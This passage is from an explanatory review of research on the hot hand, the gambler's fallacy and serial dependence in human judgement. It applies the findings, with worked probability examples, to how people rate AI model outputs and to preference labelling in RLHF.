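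In that case the average gap across all players would be 3.8 points, which is less than the standard error of 4.7 in the Cornell data. By their formula, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 17,000 shots, but the Cornell players took only about 2,500. With so few shots, the original finding of no hot hand was weak evidence against one, and the later estimate of +13 could be far too high, because a small study is most likely to reach significance when luck has exaggerated the effect.

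### Streaks in contests and games

Records of real games contain far more shots, but they can show a hot hand where none exists. Suppose that half of all free throws come from players who make 90% of them and half from players who make 60%, and that nobody is streaky. If an analyst pools the players, the success rate is 78% after a hit and 66% after a miss, because a player who has just scored is more likely to be a 90% shooter. Pooling therefore raises the measured gap, which is the opposite of the effect of streak selection bias.

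Studies that account for differences between players still find a small hot-hand effect in free throws. According to *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), Arkes (2010) examined a whole NBA season and found that making one free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. In *Hot Shots*, Lantis and Nesson (2021) used 12 seasons of data and found an increase of about 2 percentage points, which grew to 4.5 after three or four made free throws in a row. In the same games, they found no hot hand in field goals, the shots taken during play. Making one field goal had no effect on the next, and longer streaks made a hit slightly less likely.

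One possible reason is that players and opponents react to success in ways that could hide a real hot hand. Lantis and Nesson found that a player who has just scored is more likely to take the team's next shot, takes it sooner and from farther away, and faces closer defence.

In the NBA three-point contest, each player takes five undefended shots from each of five places around the court. Miller and Sanjurjo, in *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand*, studied 29 years of broadcasts and found considerable evidence of streaky shooting. Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, used an extended version of the same data and found that after a hit, the chance of making the next shot from the same place rose by 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points. When the player moved to a new place, earlier hits made no difference, even if there had been three in a row.

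The two teams disagree partly because they treated the start of each round differently. Miller and Sanjurjo counted the first three shots as shots that didn't follow a streak. Players tend to miss more at the start, so this made later shots look better by comparison. Leaving out these early shots lowers Miller and Sanjurjo's estimate for the first shot in a new place from almost 9 points to about 5. Lantis and Nesson's method, which also compares players differently, reduces it to nothing.

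Lantis and Nesson conclude that the hot hand is probably absent from ordinary play, where players rarely take two shots from the same spot. This is hard to reconcile with a large effect at Cornell, where players moved after every shot. Either those moves were too small to matter, or much of the +13 figure comes from luck and Shooter 109.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) examined 153 NBA players, accounting for shot quality. The average effect was negative, but some players were significantly streaky. Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From streaks to synergies*, describe the hot hand as "partially rehabilitated" and look for a similar pattern in team results over six seasons. Teams won 54.5% of the games that followed a win, which the researchers take as a sign of momentum. But pooling strong and weak teams could produce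 the same figure without momentum, as it would if teams' win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around a mean of 50%.

Their other test avoids this problem by shuffling each team's results within a season. Winning streaks of six games were about 15% more common than in the shuffled seasons, while losing streaks of similar length were no more common. The extra winning streaks don't prove that winning one game helps a team win the next, because a run of home games or weak opponents would also produce a streak.

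### Do people notice streaks, and do they exaggerate them?

Even if some shooting is streaky, people might be unable to tell when a player is hot, or they might notice real streakiness but overestimate it. The original study treated belief in the hot hand as simply true or false, but the belief can be partly right.

Some evidence suggests that people can detect changes in a player's form. Before each shot at Cornell, the shooter and an observer each placed a high or a low bet on whether it would go in. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky analyzed each bettor's predictions separately and concluded that the bettors couldn't predict the outcome. When Miller and Sanjurjo combined the bets, they found that players' shooting percentage was about 7 percentage points higher after high bets than after low ones. In one of Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiments, semi-professional players ranked their teammates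 by how much each one improved after three hits in a row. The rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the teammates' actual improvement in shooting sessions that the rankers hadn't watched. This correlation is strong, but the rankers were a small group who knew one another's play well.

It is less clear whether people exaggerate the hot hand, because researchers have seldom measured belief and performance in the same terms. The closest comparison is for free throws. In the 1985 survey, fans asked to imagine a player who makes 70% of free throws expected, on average, 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss. That 8-point gap is roughly three times the 2 or 3 points that later studies found. For field goals, the fans expected a 19-point gap, while *Hot Shots* found none.

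These comparisons suggest that fans do exaggerate, but Ritzwoller and Romano urge caution because the survey asked about an imaginary player, and asking what happens "after a hit" may lead respondents to think that hits matter. They propose a better test, in which observers state the probability of success before every shot and earn more money for accurate estimates. The experiment would need many thousands of shots to measure streakiness accurately, and without that an accurate measure of belief is of little use.

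People can also benefit from acting on streaks even if they are wrong about the hot hand. Burns (2004), in *Heuristics as beliefs and as behaviors*, separates whether the behaviour is useful from whether the belief is true. A team that doesn't know who its best shooter is could sensibly pass to whoever has scored several times in a row. Good shooters have more streaks than poor ones, so a streak is evidence of skill even if every shot is independent.

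### When a rater's belief in streaks is an error

None of these studies involved ratings of AI outputs, but the basketball dispute shows what a developer needs to know before calling a rater's belief in streaks a mistake. For example, a rater might expect good answers to follow good answers. As in the earlier example, half the prompts are easy, and the rater approves 90% of the answers to those and 50% of the answers to the others.

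If the software shuffles the prompts thoroughly, the next answer has a 70% chance of approval whatever came before. If it presents easy and hard prompts in separate long blocks, the chance is about 76% after an approval and 57% after a disapproval. This 19-point gap is larger than any corrected gap in the basketball studies. A rater who believes in streaks is therefore right when the prompts come in blocks but not when they are shuffled, even though the model samples each answer separately in both cases.

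Other features of the work can also create real streaks. A queue may contain several answers from one model followed by several from another, or the developer may update the model partway through. Even when the outputs are independent, a rater who doesn't yet know how good a model is can reasonably think better of it after several good answers. The mistake is expecting more from the next answer than the model's underlying success rate justifies.

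A permutation test on the ratings wouldn't always show which case applies. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* notes that the test suits trials that are all alike, such as free throws. In a queue with blocks of hard and easy prompts, the prompts would make the ratings look streakier in their real order than when shuffled, whatever the rater believed.

A rater who correctly expects a streak still makes a rating error if that expectation raises the score of a borderline answer. A developer can call this an error without knowing anything about the order of the outputs. To judge whether the expectation itself was wrong, the developer needs a record of which model produced each answer, how the software ordered the prompts, and whether each answer was sampled independently or depended on earlier ones.

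## What raters infer about a model from a run of outputs

A rater who sees a streak of good answers may expect another good one or a bad one, depending largely on what the rater thinks produced the streak and how much the rater already knows about that source. A language model is an awkward case because it picks its words by chance but writes like a person.

### Coins, people and AI models

People tend to expect a streak to end if it comes from a coin or a roulette wheel, and to continue if it comes from a skilled person. One experiment found both expectations in the same people. Thirty-two students guessed red or blue before each of 200 spins of a simulated roulette wheel and said how confident they were. The longer a colour's streak lasted, the less likely they were to guess that colour again. But after several correct guesses in a row, they became more confident in their next guess, even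 though their wins were as random as the colours.

One explanation is that people expect a streak to continue when they think someone is trying to produce it. Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010), in *The intentional mind and the hot hand*, found that perceiving intentions has this effect. Braga and Jacinto (2024), in *May the intentional candidate win*, found that the effect was stronger in people who tend to see intentions in objects. Raters who think of a chatbot as trying to help may therefore be more likely than others to expect its good answers to continue, though nobody in these studies rated a chatbot.

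Reputation also affects how people interpret a streak. In Braga and Jacinto's first experiment, 198 people played the manager of a sales department and predicted the outcome of a salesperson's next negotiation after three successes in a row. Some learned that the salesperson closed 90%, 50% or 10% of deals overall, and others learned no rate. Across three such experiments, people expected less success from a salesperson with a low rate than from one with a high or unknown rate, and saw the weak salesperson's streak as less intentional. Similarly, a rater who knows which model wrote an answer might credit three good answers to skill if the model is famous and to luck if it isn't. This is partly sensible, because past performance is evidence, but it makes the rater's label depend on more than the text.

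Intention may not be the main reason for the difference between coins and people. Most people know that a coin lands heads half the time, but they don't know how often a particular salesperson succeeds, so a streak can reasonably raise their estimate. Rao and Hastie separated the two explanations by giving people the same information about the success rates of three sources: a bingo machine drawing red and blue balls with replacement, an investment analyst whose portfolio rose or fell, and a company's share price.

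When people knew nothing about the rates, they expected streaks to continue whatever the source. Each extra outcome in a streak raised the average stated chance of another by about five percentage points, and this increase didn't differ significantly between the sources. When people learned that both outcomes were equally common, the average stated chance that a streak would continue stayed below 50% at every length for the bingo machine. For the analyst and the share price, it rose above 50% once a streak reached four, even though the instructions had fixed the rate. Perhaps people didn't believe that a human or a market could have a fixed rate.

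Raters seldom know how often a model succeeds on a given kind of prompt. Rao and Hastie's results suggest that, without this knowledge, most raters will expect good answers to follow good answers, whether they think of the model as a machine or as something like a person. The results also suggest that a minority will expect the opposite, because even with unknown rates, between 7% and 20% of the people who gave numerical estimates became less inclined to expect a repeat as the streak grew.

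### An experiment with AI predictions

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, tested how people react to streaks by an AI. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the responses of 810, leaving out the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. After each sequence, they decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success, and they could earn money for being right.

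The groups differed only in what they were told about the source of the outcomes. One group was told that each outcome showed whether an AI model had correctly predicted a share price's rise or fall. Another was told that a person had made the predictions. The third was told that each outcome came from rolling a die, and that a roll counted as a success if it beat a fixed but unknown threshold.

The researchers first measured how much people responded to the number of successes by comparing each sequence with its opposite, in which successes and failures were swapped. People counted on the next outcome more often after the mostly successful sequences, by 56 percentage points in the AI group, 61 in the human group and 30 in the dice group. The gap between the AI and human groups was significant in a regression that used every decision, but not in a simpler test that used one average per person.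 Both groups differed clearly from the dice group.

People in the dice group were about 13 percentage points less likely to count on another success after sequences that ended in a streak, such as SFSFSSSS, than after the same outcomes in reverse, SSSSFSFS. This is consistent with the gambler's fallacy. The order made little difference on average in the AI and human groups, although the regression showed a slight expectation of reversal in the AI group.

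Treating the source as a matter of chance led people in the dice group to ignore some useful evidence. A die has no skill, but the threshold for success was unknown, and past rolls were evidence about it. If all six thresholds were equally likely, the chance of another success was about 70% after six successes in eight rolls and 30% after two. The best strategy was to count on success after every mostly successful sequence and never after a mostly unsuccessful one. The dice group counted on success only about 65% of the time after mostly successful sequences and about 40% of the time after mostly unsuccessful ones, compared with about 80% and just over 20% in the AI and human groups.

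Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human". Their participants responded to an AI's streaks almost exactly as they did to a person's, and showed no sign of judging its failures more harshly, although earlier research had found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. However, the participants were predicting the next success, not scoring answers. Unlike a share-price forecast, which is either right or wrong, a long answer can be good in some ways and bad in others, so a rater's expectation has more room to affect the score.

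People may also have more than two ideas about where a sequence comes from. Fischer and Savranevski (2015), in *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, asked people to describe what might have produced various sequences. The answers fell into four categories, two of which were chance devices and human performance. A rater could think of a language model as something other than these two.

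### How one belief leads to opposite errors

People who believe in the law of small numbers expect even a short sample to closely resemble its source. This belief can lead to both the gambler's fallacy and an exaggerated belief in streaks, though the two seem to be opposite mistakes. Rabin (2002) showed how in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, using a mathematical model of a person who thinks of random outcomes as balls drawn from an urn and not put back.

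Suppose a rater knows that an AI model gives good answers half the time. The chance that the next answer is good is always 50%. A rater who believes in the law of small numbers instead commits the gambler's fallacy, reasoning as if the answers were drawn without replacement from an urn of ten balls, five of them good. After two good draws, three of the remaining eight balls are good, so the rater puts the chance of a third good answer at 3/8, or about 38%.

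Now suppose the rater doesn't know whether the model is right 50% or 80% of the time and sees three good answers. The true probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 for the better model and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the weaker one, so the evidence favours the better model by 4.1 to 1. The rater calculates

- (8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) = 0.467 for the 80% model, and
- (5/10) × (4/9) × (3/8) = 0.083 for the 50% model,

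which favours the better model by 5.6 to 1. The rater thinks that a mediocre model would have produced a bad answer by now, and so gives the streak too much weight as evidence of quality.

The table extends the calculation to longer streaks. The middle columns show how strongly a streak of good answers favours the 80% model over the 50% model. The last column shows the probability the rater would assign to another good answer from a model known to be right half the time.

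| Good answers in a row | Correct odds | Odds with a ten-ball urn | Expected chance of another from a 50% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 38% |
| 3 | 4.1 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 6.6 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 10.5 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 0% |

After five good answers, the rater's odds in favour of the better model are more than five times too high. A sixth would convince the rater that the model can't be the 50% model, because that model's urn holds only five good balls. In fact, a 50% model has a 1 in 64 chance of giving six good answers in a row. A smaller urn represents a stronger belief. With 100 balls, three good answers favour the better model by 4.2 to 1, which is almost correct.

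A rater can overrate a model and still underestimate the chance that its next answer will be good. If the two models seemed equally likely at first, then after three good answers the rater is 85% sure that the model is the better one, when 80% would be correct. But the rater also thinks that good balls are running out, and so gives the next answer a 65% chance of being good instead of the correct 74%. If the rater imagines a full urn again, perhaps at the start of a new session, this estimate rises to 75%, which is slightly too high.

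Rabin and Vayanos developed the idea further in 2010. In their account, as Rao and Hastie describe it, someone who is unsure of the success rate starts by expecting a streak to end. If it doesn't, the person is too surprised and raises their estimate of the success rate too far. As the streak goes on, the person shifts from the gambler's fallacy to expecting the streak to continue.

Rao and Hastie found signs of this change when they asked 300 people to choose whether a streak would continue or end, without any information about success rates. Most expected very short streaks to end. The majority switched to predicting continuation when the streak reached four for the analyst and the share price, and five for the bingo machine. When people could state a probability instead, they were more inclined to expect continuation. The question's format therefore affects which expectation people report,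 and a rater who must pick one of two answers may behave differently from one who gives a score.

There is good evidence that people hold this belief. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports paid experiments in which people overestimated how likely short random sequences were to resemble their source. The urn, however, is only a convenient way to describe the belief. Many of Rao and Hastie's participants still expected streaks to end, even though the researchers had made sure they understood that the bingo machine replaced each ball.

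Rabin's model also predicts that investors will see differences in skill between fund managers whom Rabin assumes to be equally skilled. The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose many models are each correct exactly half the time, and a rater sees three answers from each. The three answers will be all correct or all wrong in 25% of cases. A rater who reasons as if the answers were drawn without replacement from a ten-ball urn expects this in only 17% of cases, and may explain the extra uniform runs by concluding that some models are much better than others.

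### Five prompts are too few to compare two models

Many people try a new model on a handful of prompts and decide whether it is better than the one they already use. Suppose that one model is right 80% of the time and another is right 60% of the time, that each answers five prompts, and that every answer is independent. The number of right answers from each model follows the binomial distribution:

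probability of k right answers = C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ,

where p is the model's success rate and C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the five answers are right. Comparing every possible pair of scores gives the following results:

- the better model wins in about 64% of sessions;
- the two models tie in about 21%;
- the weaker model wins in about 14%.

In more than a third of sessions, a rater who marks every answer correctly will fail to identify the better model, even though the gap between the models is large. With 20 prompts, the weaker model wins in only about 6% of sessions and ties in about 5%.

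A rater who believes in the law of small numbers would be too confident in the result of the five-prompt test. Suppose the rater treats each model's outputs as draws without replacement from an urn of ten balls, with six good balls for the weaker model and eight for the stronger. The rater would then put the chance that the weaker model wins at 7%, when it is actually about 14%.

The calculation assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the rater can tell which. A rater who judges essays has to decide how good each one is, which adds error that the calculation leaves out. However, the calculation overstates the error in comparing two models if both answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel.

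### How users explain answers that vary

People can allow for chance in a model's answers only if they know chance is involved. Interviews and experiments suggest that many people poorly understand how these systems work. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about privacy and asked how they thought ChatGPT produced its answers. The explanations varied, and some reflected misunderstandings that made it harder to reason about the risks of sharing personal information. The study is too small to show how common each misunderstanding is.

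Programming provides a clearer test because a computer can check whether an answer works. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 students who had completed one introductory course to describe simple programs in words to a language model. Each student attempted eight of the 48 problems. The researchers showed students example inputs and outputs for each program, so that they had to write their own descriptions, and tested the model's code automatically. If the code failed, students could edit their prompt and try again.

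The students struggled even though the problems matched what they had already learned. Nguyen and colleagues found that the students' ideas about the model differed greatly from how it works. They also examined how the model's randomness affected the students' success, since the same prompt can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next.

This randomness makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose a student's prompt produces working code 60% of the time, and the first attempt fails. The student changes a word that makes no difference, so the next attempt still has a 60% chance of working. If it works, the student could easily conclude that the new word fixed the problem. Even an edit that lowered the success rate to 50% would seem to help half the time. To find out whether an edit helped, the student would have to run both versions several times, but someone who thinks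 a prompt determines its answer has no reason to do that.

If a model answers a question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, a rater who doesn't know that answers vary by chance may mistakenly think that the model has changed or that a slight difference in the prompt's wording caused the worse answer. Seeing several answers to the same prompt together would make the variation easier to notice.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

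Users sometimes complain that a chatbot isn't as good as it used to be. They can be right, since a developer can release a faulty update, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2025. But even if a model hadn't changed, some users would have reason to complain because they would, by chance, get a run of worse outputs than before.

Suppose a model never changes, and each of its answers independently has an 80% chance of being good. A user who asks 20 questions has about an 11% chance of getting at least three bad answers in a row. With 100 questions, the chance is 47%. Someone who imagines the answers being drawn without replacement from an urn of ten balls, two of them bad, would think three bad answers in a row were impossible and conclude that the model must have got worse.

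Comparing one week with the next isn't reliable either. If a user asks an unchanged model 20 questions each week, it will give at least four fewer good answers in the second week about 8% of the time. Among 100,000 such users, about 8,000 would see their success rate drop by 20 percentage points or more. If even a small fraction of them post about it, they will produce many apparently independent reports of a decline.

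First impressions can add to the effect. If a model gives good answers 80% of the time, about a third of new users will get five good answers to their first five questions. Some may be impressed enough to keep using the model, but 67% of them will get at least one bad answer in the next five. The model seems to them to have declined because they were lucky at first.

Suppose a real fault lowers the success rate from 80% to 76% between the two weeks. The chance that a user gets at least four fewer good answers rises from about 8% to 15%. One user's report is weak evidence of a fault, since a drop this large is less than twice as likely with the fault as without it. But the total number of reports is useful, because about 15,000 of the 100,000 users would see such a drop instead of 8,000. To interpret that total, the developer needs to know how many complaints to expect when nothing is wrong,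 and must allow for the possibility that one widely read complaint prompts others.

The developer's own tests could also miss the fault. Suppose the developer runs 500 questions before and after the change, and the chance of a right answer again falls from 80% to 76%. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a real drop of 4 points would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. If the fault affected only the servers that users reach, a test run on other servers would not detect it. A clean test result therefore doesn't prove that the users are wrong.

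These figures are calculations, not measurements of real complaints. Real users ask different questions each week, and harder questions can make a model seem worse. People also notice more faults as they become familiar with a system, which would produce complaints even if they understood chance perfectly. The calculations still show that an accurate report of a bad week isn't enough to tell whether the model has changed.

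### When beliefs about a model change the labels

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence, from a study of self-driving cars, that people's beliefs about an AI system's ability change which of its behaviours they prefer. An inflated opinion of a model could therefore affect preference labels, though it wouldn't necessarily, since a rater could misjudge the model and still compare two answers fairly.

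One example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from the edge. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that makes enough mistakes should take the long one. If the time saved is worth 10 points and a crash loses 100, the cliff road is worth taking only if the chance of a crash is below about 9%. Two raters with the same values can therefore prefer different roads if one thinks the chance is 5% and the other thinks it is 15%.

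Dandekar and colleagues express this as a formula for the probability that a rater prefers behaviour X to behaviour Y:

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(αA_X) / [exp(αA_X) + exp(αA_Y)].

A_X measures how good the actions in X are compared with the system's usual behaviour, if the system then continues as the rater expects. The number α measures how consistently the rater chooses the better option. In the more usual formula, A_X is calculated as if the system will continue perfectly. The new formula uses the rater's belief about how the system will continue, so a wrong belief can produce a wrong label.

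The researchers tested the consequences in a simulation where a simple agent crossed a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent took random steps some of the time, and simulated raters chose between routes while assuming a certain level of randomness. When the agent took no random steps, training on labels from raters who correctly assumed this gave an average score of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when raters assumed 50% random steps. When the agent took 50% random steps, the correct assumption gave −7.36, while assuming no random steps gave −8.45 because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliff. At 10% random steps, however, raters who assumed none produced a better agent than raters who assumed the correct level.

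To test whether real people behave this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a car that drove safely and overtook a slower vehicle. Another group saw a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which a car drove legally along the same path, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015).

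The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, after attention checks and random removals to make the groups equal in size, and used only the choices that people were extremely confident about. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs can change labels, but weak evidence about how much they do in ordinary work.

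The raters in this study weren't necessarily making a mistake when they considered what the car could safely do, since the instructions asked them to help improve it. Dandekar and colleagues suggest occasionally showing raters the system's current behaviour so that their beliefs stay accurate. But if those demonstrations are a few random samples, a lucky or unlucky run could mislead the raters. A belief in the law of small numbers would make this worse, because it leads people to treat a few samples as representative of what the system can do.

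The same problem could arise when raters compare AI agents that write software. One agent might plan to rewrite a whole program, and another to make a small, safe repair. A rater may prefer the rewrite after just seeing several ambitious rewrites succeed, or the repair after just seeing several fail. The model's future behaviour matters much less when raters judge a finished piece of text, and they have little reason to consider it if asked only which answer is better.

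## How one judgement changes the next

A rater forms an opinion of a model over many answers, but a single answer can also affect the rating of the next one. Researchers have measured this effect, called serial dependence, in asylum judges, loan officers, baseball umpires and people who label text. They have barely studied it in people who rate AI outputs, so most conclusions about those raters are inferred from other research.

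### How an expectation changes a decision

A false expectation about chance doesn't always change a rating, because the rater also reads the answer. The expectation matters most when the answer is hard to judge.

The rater in the earlier example knows that half of a model's answers are good but reasons as if they came from a ten-ball urn. This rater puts the chance of another good answer at 44% after one good answer and 38% after two, then combines that expectation with the evidence in the next answer's text. Evidence of 9 to 1 means that the text has features nine times as common in good answers as in bad ones.

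| Evidence that the answer is good | Correct probability | Rater's estimate after one good answer | Rater's estimate after two good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 88% | 84% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 55% | 47% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 8% | 6% |

If the rater approves every answer that seems more likely to be good than bad, the false expectation doesn't change the rating of a clearly good or clearly bad answer. But after two good answers, it leads the rater to reject a slightly promising answer that deserves approval. When the text gives no evidence either way, the rater decides based on the expectation alone.

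*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) adds imperfect evidence about each case to Rabin's urn model. The resulting model predicts that people will tend to reverse their previous decision, especially when the evidence is weak, after a streak, or if they approve about half of all cases.

They tested these predictions on three kinds of professional decision, using the regression

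decision = β₀ + β₁ × previous decision + controls + error,

where a decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. If β₁ is −0.03, an approval is 3 percentage points less likely after an approval than after a rejection.

The regression has to account for differences between judges, because pooling lenient and strict judges would push β₁ upwards, just as pooling strong and weak free-throw shooters exaggerates the hot hand. Comparing each decision with the judge's average would push β₁ downwards, because that average includes the decision itself. This downward bias is closely related to the one that misled the early basketball researchers. Chen and colleagues avoid it by leaving the current decision out of the average.

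### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

In the United States, immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. Chen and colleagues examined 150,357 of these decisions, made by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally hear them in the order they arrive, so there is no obvious reason for weak cases to follow strong ones.

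Across all decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The difference was 3.3 points in a narrower set of 23,990 decisions. This set left out judges who granted or denied nearly all applications of a given kind. It included only decisions where the judge had heard the previous case on the same day and both cases had begun in the same way, either with a voluntary application or with a government attempt to deport the person. There are theoretical reasons to expect a larger effect in this group, but the 3.3-point difference doesn't describe asylum judges in general.

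Within the narrower set, the effect was about three times as large when both applicants came from the same country. The effect was 4.8 points for judges with less than eight years' experience and 1.6 points for more experienced judges. Judges were also 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials.

To estimate how many decisions the previous case changed, Chen and colleagues use the formula

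share of decisions reversed = −2β₁a(1 − a),

where a is the overall approval rate. For example, if a is 50% and β₁ is −0.2, the chance of approval is 40% after an approval and 60% after a rejection. Both are 10 points away from 50%, so about 10% of decisions change. In the narrower set of asylum cases, the figure was 1.6%. The records don't show which applicants deserved asylum, so nobody can point to particular decisions that were wrong.

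Mistakes are easier to identify with loans, because borrowers eventually repay or default. The economists Cole, Kanz and Klapper had loan officers in India review real applications from the past, in sessions of six. The officers knew that their decisions wouldn't affect any borrower. The experimenters assigned one of three pay schemes at random:

- flat pay gave 20 rupees for every approval and nothing for a rejection;
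- a stronger scheme gave 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for rejecting either;
- the strongest scheme gave 50 rupees for approving a good loan, took away 100 for approving a bad one and gave nothing for a rejection.

Chen and colleagues found that, under flat pay, 188 of these officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Under the other two schemes the difference was close to zero. Among moderate officers, who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the difference was 23 points under flat pay, enough to reverse about 9% of their decisions. It was about 5 points under each of the other schemes. The results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for whether the current loan was good, so the reversals were errors.

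The 9% figure is the most striking in the study but also one of the least precise. It is based on fewer than 300 decisions, and the 23-point difference behind it has a margin of error of about 13 points.

About 85% of the loan sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the loans really were like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. The second loan had a 3/5 chance of being good if the first was good and a 4/5 chance if the first was bad, so an officer who noticed the pattern would have been right to expect reversals. Chen and colleagues doubt that the officers noticed. The experimenters had told them that the loans came at random from a large pool, and the officers whose pay depended on accuracy, who had the most to gain from spotting the pattern, reversed themselves least.

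Baseball provides by far the most data. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire must call it a "strike" if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a "ball" if it missed. A tracking system records the path of every pitch, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches that crossed the plate in the same place. In almost 900,000 pairs of consecutive calls between 2008 and 2012, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The difference was 3.5 points for pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge of the zone, but only 0.2 points for pitches that were obviously in or out. These results fit the idea that an expectation matters most when the evidence is weak. Pitchers can't have caused the effect by aiming away from the zone after a strike, because they were slightly more likely to throw another strike.

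Umpires who made fewer mistakes in their other games were less prone to follow one decision with the opposite one, as were loan officers who were older or more experienced, or who spent longer on the application. They may have had the same false expectation about chance as the others but relied on it less because they had better evidence about the case. By the same reasoning, a rater who checks a program by running it should be less affected than one who only glances at the code, even if both believe that a bad answer is due.

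### Why contrast remains a possible explanation

Other motives could also make people alternate. An official with a quota, for instance, has less room to approve a case after approving the last one. But the effect of a quota should depend only on the number of recent approvals, not their order. Asylum judges were less likely to grant a case after a denial followed by a grant than after a grant followed by a denial, and umpires showed a similar pattern. Loan officers did not, but they had no quota that could explain their alternation.

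Umpires' tendency to reverse themselves was 0.7 points after a wrong call and 1.8 points after a correct one. If they were trying to be fair by making up for a doubtful call with a favourable one, the tendency should have been stronger after mistakes. Officials who understand chance might also want to look balanced to people who don't. This could explain some decisions by judges and umpires, but it can't easily explain the loan officers' decisions, because the experimenters never reported the order of those decisions to anyone.

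Chen and colleagues could not rule out a *contrast effect*, in which an item seems worse after a good one and better after a bad one. After a strong case, someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects the next to be weaker before seeing it, while someone subject to a contrast effect finds it weak by comparison after seeing it. Both lead to the same decision, so the researchers could not tell them apart using records that contain only decisions.

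The researchers tried to separate contrast from the gambler's fallacy by looking at the quality of the previous case. If contrast causes the reversals, an excellent application should harm the next applicant more than a barely acceptable one, even when both are approved. Among judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no reliable difference once the regression included the previous decision. That favours the gambler's fallacy, but the measures of quality were imperfect. Umpires were slightly more likely to reverse themselves after an obvious strike, as contrast predicts. The gambler's fallacy could also produce that result if people expect a reversal more strongly when they are sure about the last case. It could even cause a contrast effect, since someone who expects a weak case may see weaknesses in it.

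Teaching raters that draws are independent might correct a false expectation, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an average answer from looking poor beside an excellent one.

### Serial dependence in labels for text

The closest test to the work of AI raters is older than today's chatbots. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined labels that online workers had given to short texts. One of the datasets consisted of ratings of machine translations, so it measured human judgements of machine-written text directly. They used the regression

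label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + error.

The expert label represents the right answer, so β₁ should be zero if workers judge each text on its merits. For the translations, which had no expert labels, the researchers used the average score from at least 15 workers instead. The table shows the results for workers who passed a quality test.

| Task | Form of answer | β₁ |
|---|---|---|
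| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Yes or no | −0.17 |
| Decide which of two events happened first | One of two options | −0.57 |
| Rate the emotions in a news headline | Mainly 0 to 100 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Rate how well a translation keeps the original meaning | 100-point scale | +0.03 |

The figures for the first two tasks come from a logistic regression, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. For a case that could easily go either way, −0.17 means that a worker is about 4 percentage points less likely to choose a label if they chose it for the previous item than if they chose the other one. For −0.57, the difference is about 14 points. The translation figure means that a score one standard deviation higher on the previous translation raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations.

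Among all workers, the figures for the two tasks with two options were −0.10 and +0.20, neither significant. Some workers gave every item the same label, which creates long streaks and can hide a tendency to alternate among the others. When Mathur and colleagues removed only those workers, both figures became clearly negative.

### Why the previous item can push or pull

The negative figures are consistent with either the gambler's fallacy or contrast. The positive figure suggests *assimilation*, in which a judgement moves towards the previous one. The answer format may help to explain the difference. A worker who has two options and expects about equal numbers of each can easily feel that one is due, whereas a 100-point scale has no opposite answer to switch to. The translation workers also had no instructions about what a score of 40 or 70 meant, so the last score was a convenient starting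 point.

If the workers were using earlier scores to learn the scale, the effect should fade with practice. Among good workers it did, with β₁ falling from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third. Among workers whose scores the organisers rejected as too poor, β₁ was about 0.19 and showed no such decline.

People who rate AI outputs can also use a number as a starting point. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 online workers rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Some workers saw a standard reply with a stated score of 100, and others saw no standard. Those who saw the standard gave ratings closer to 100 and generally agreed with one another more. Raters can therefore agree more because they share a bias, not because they judge better. The standard stayed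 the same, so the experiment doesn't show that one reply's rating affects the next.

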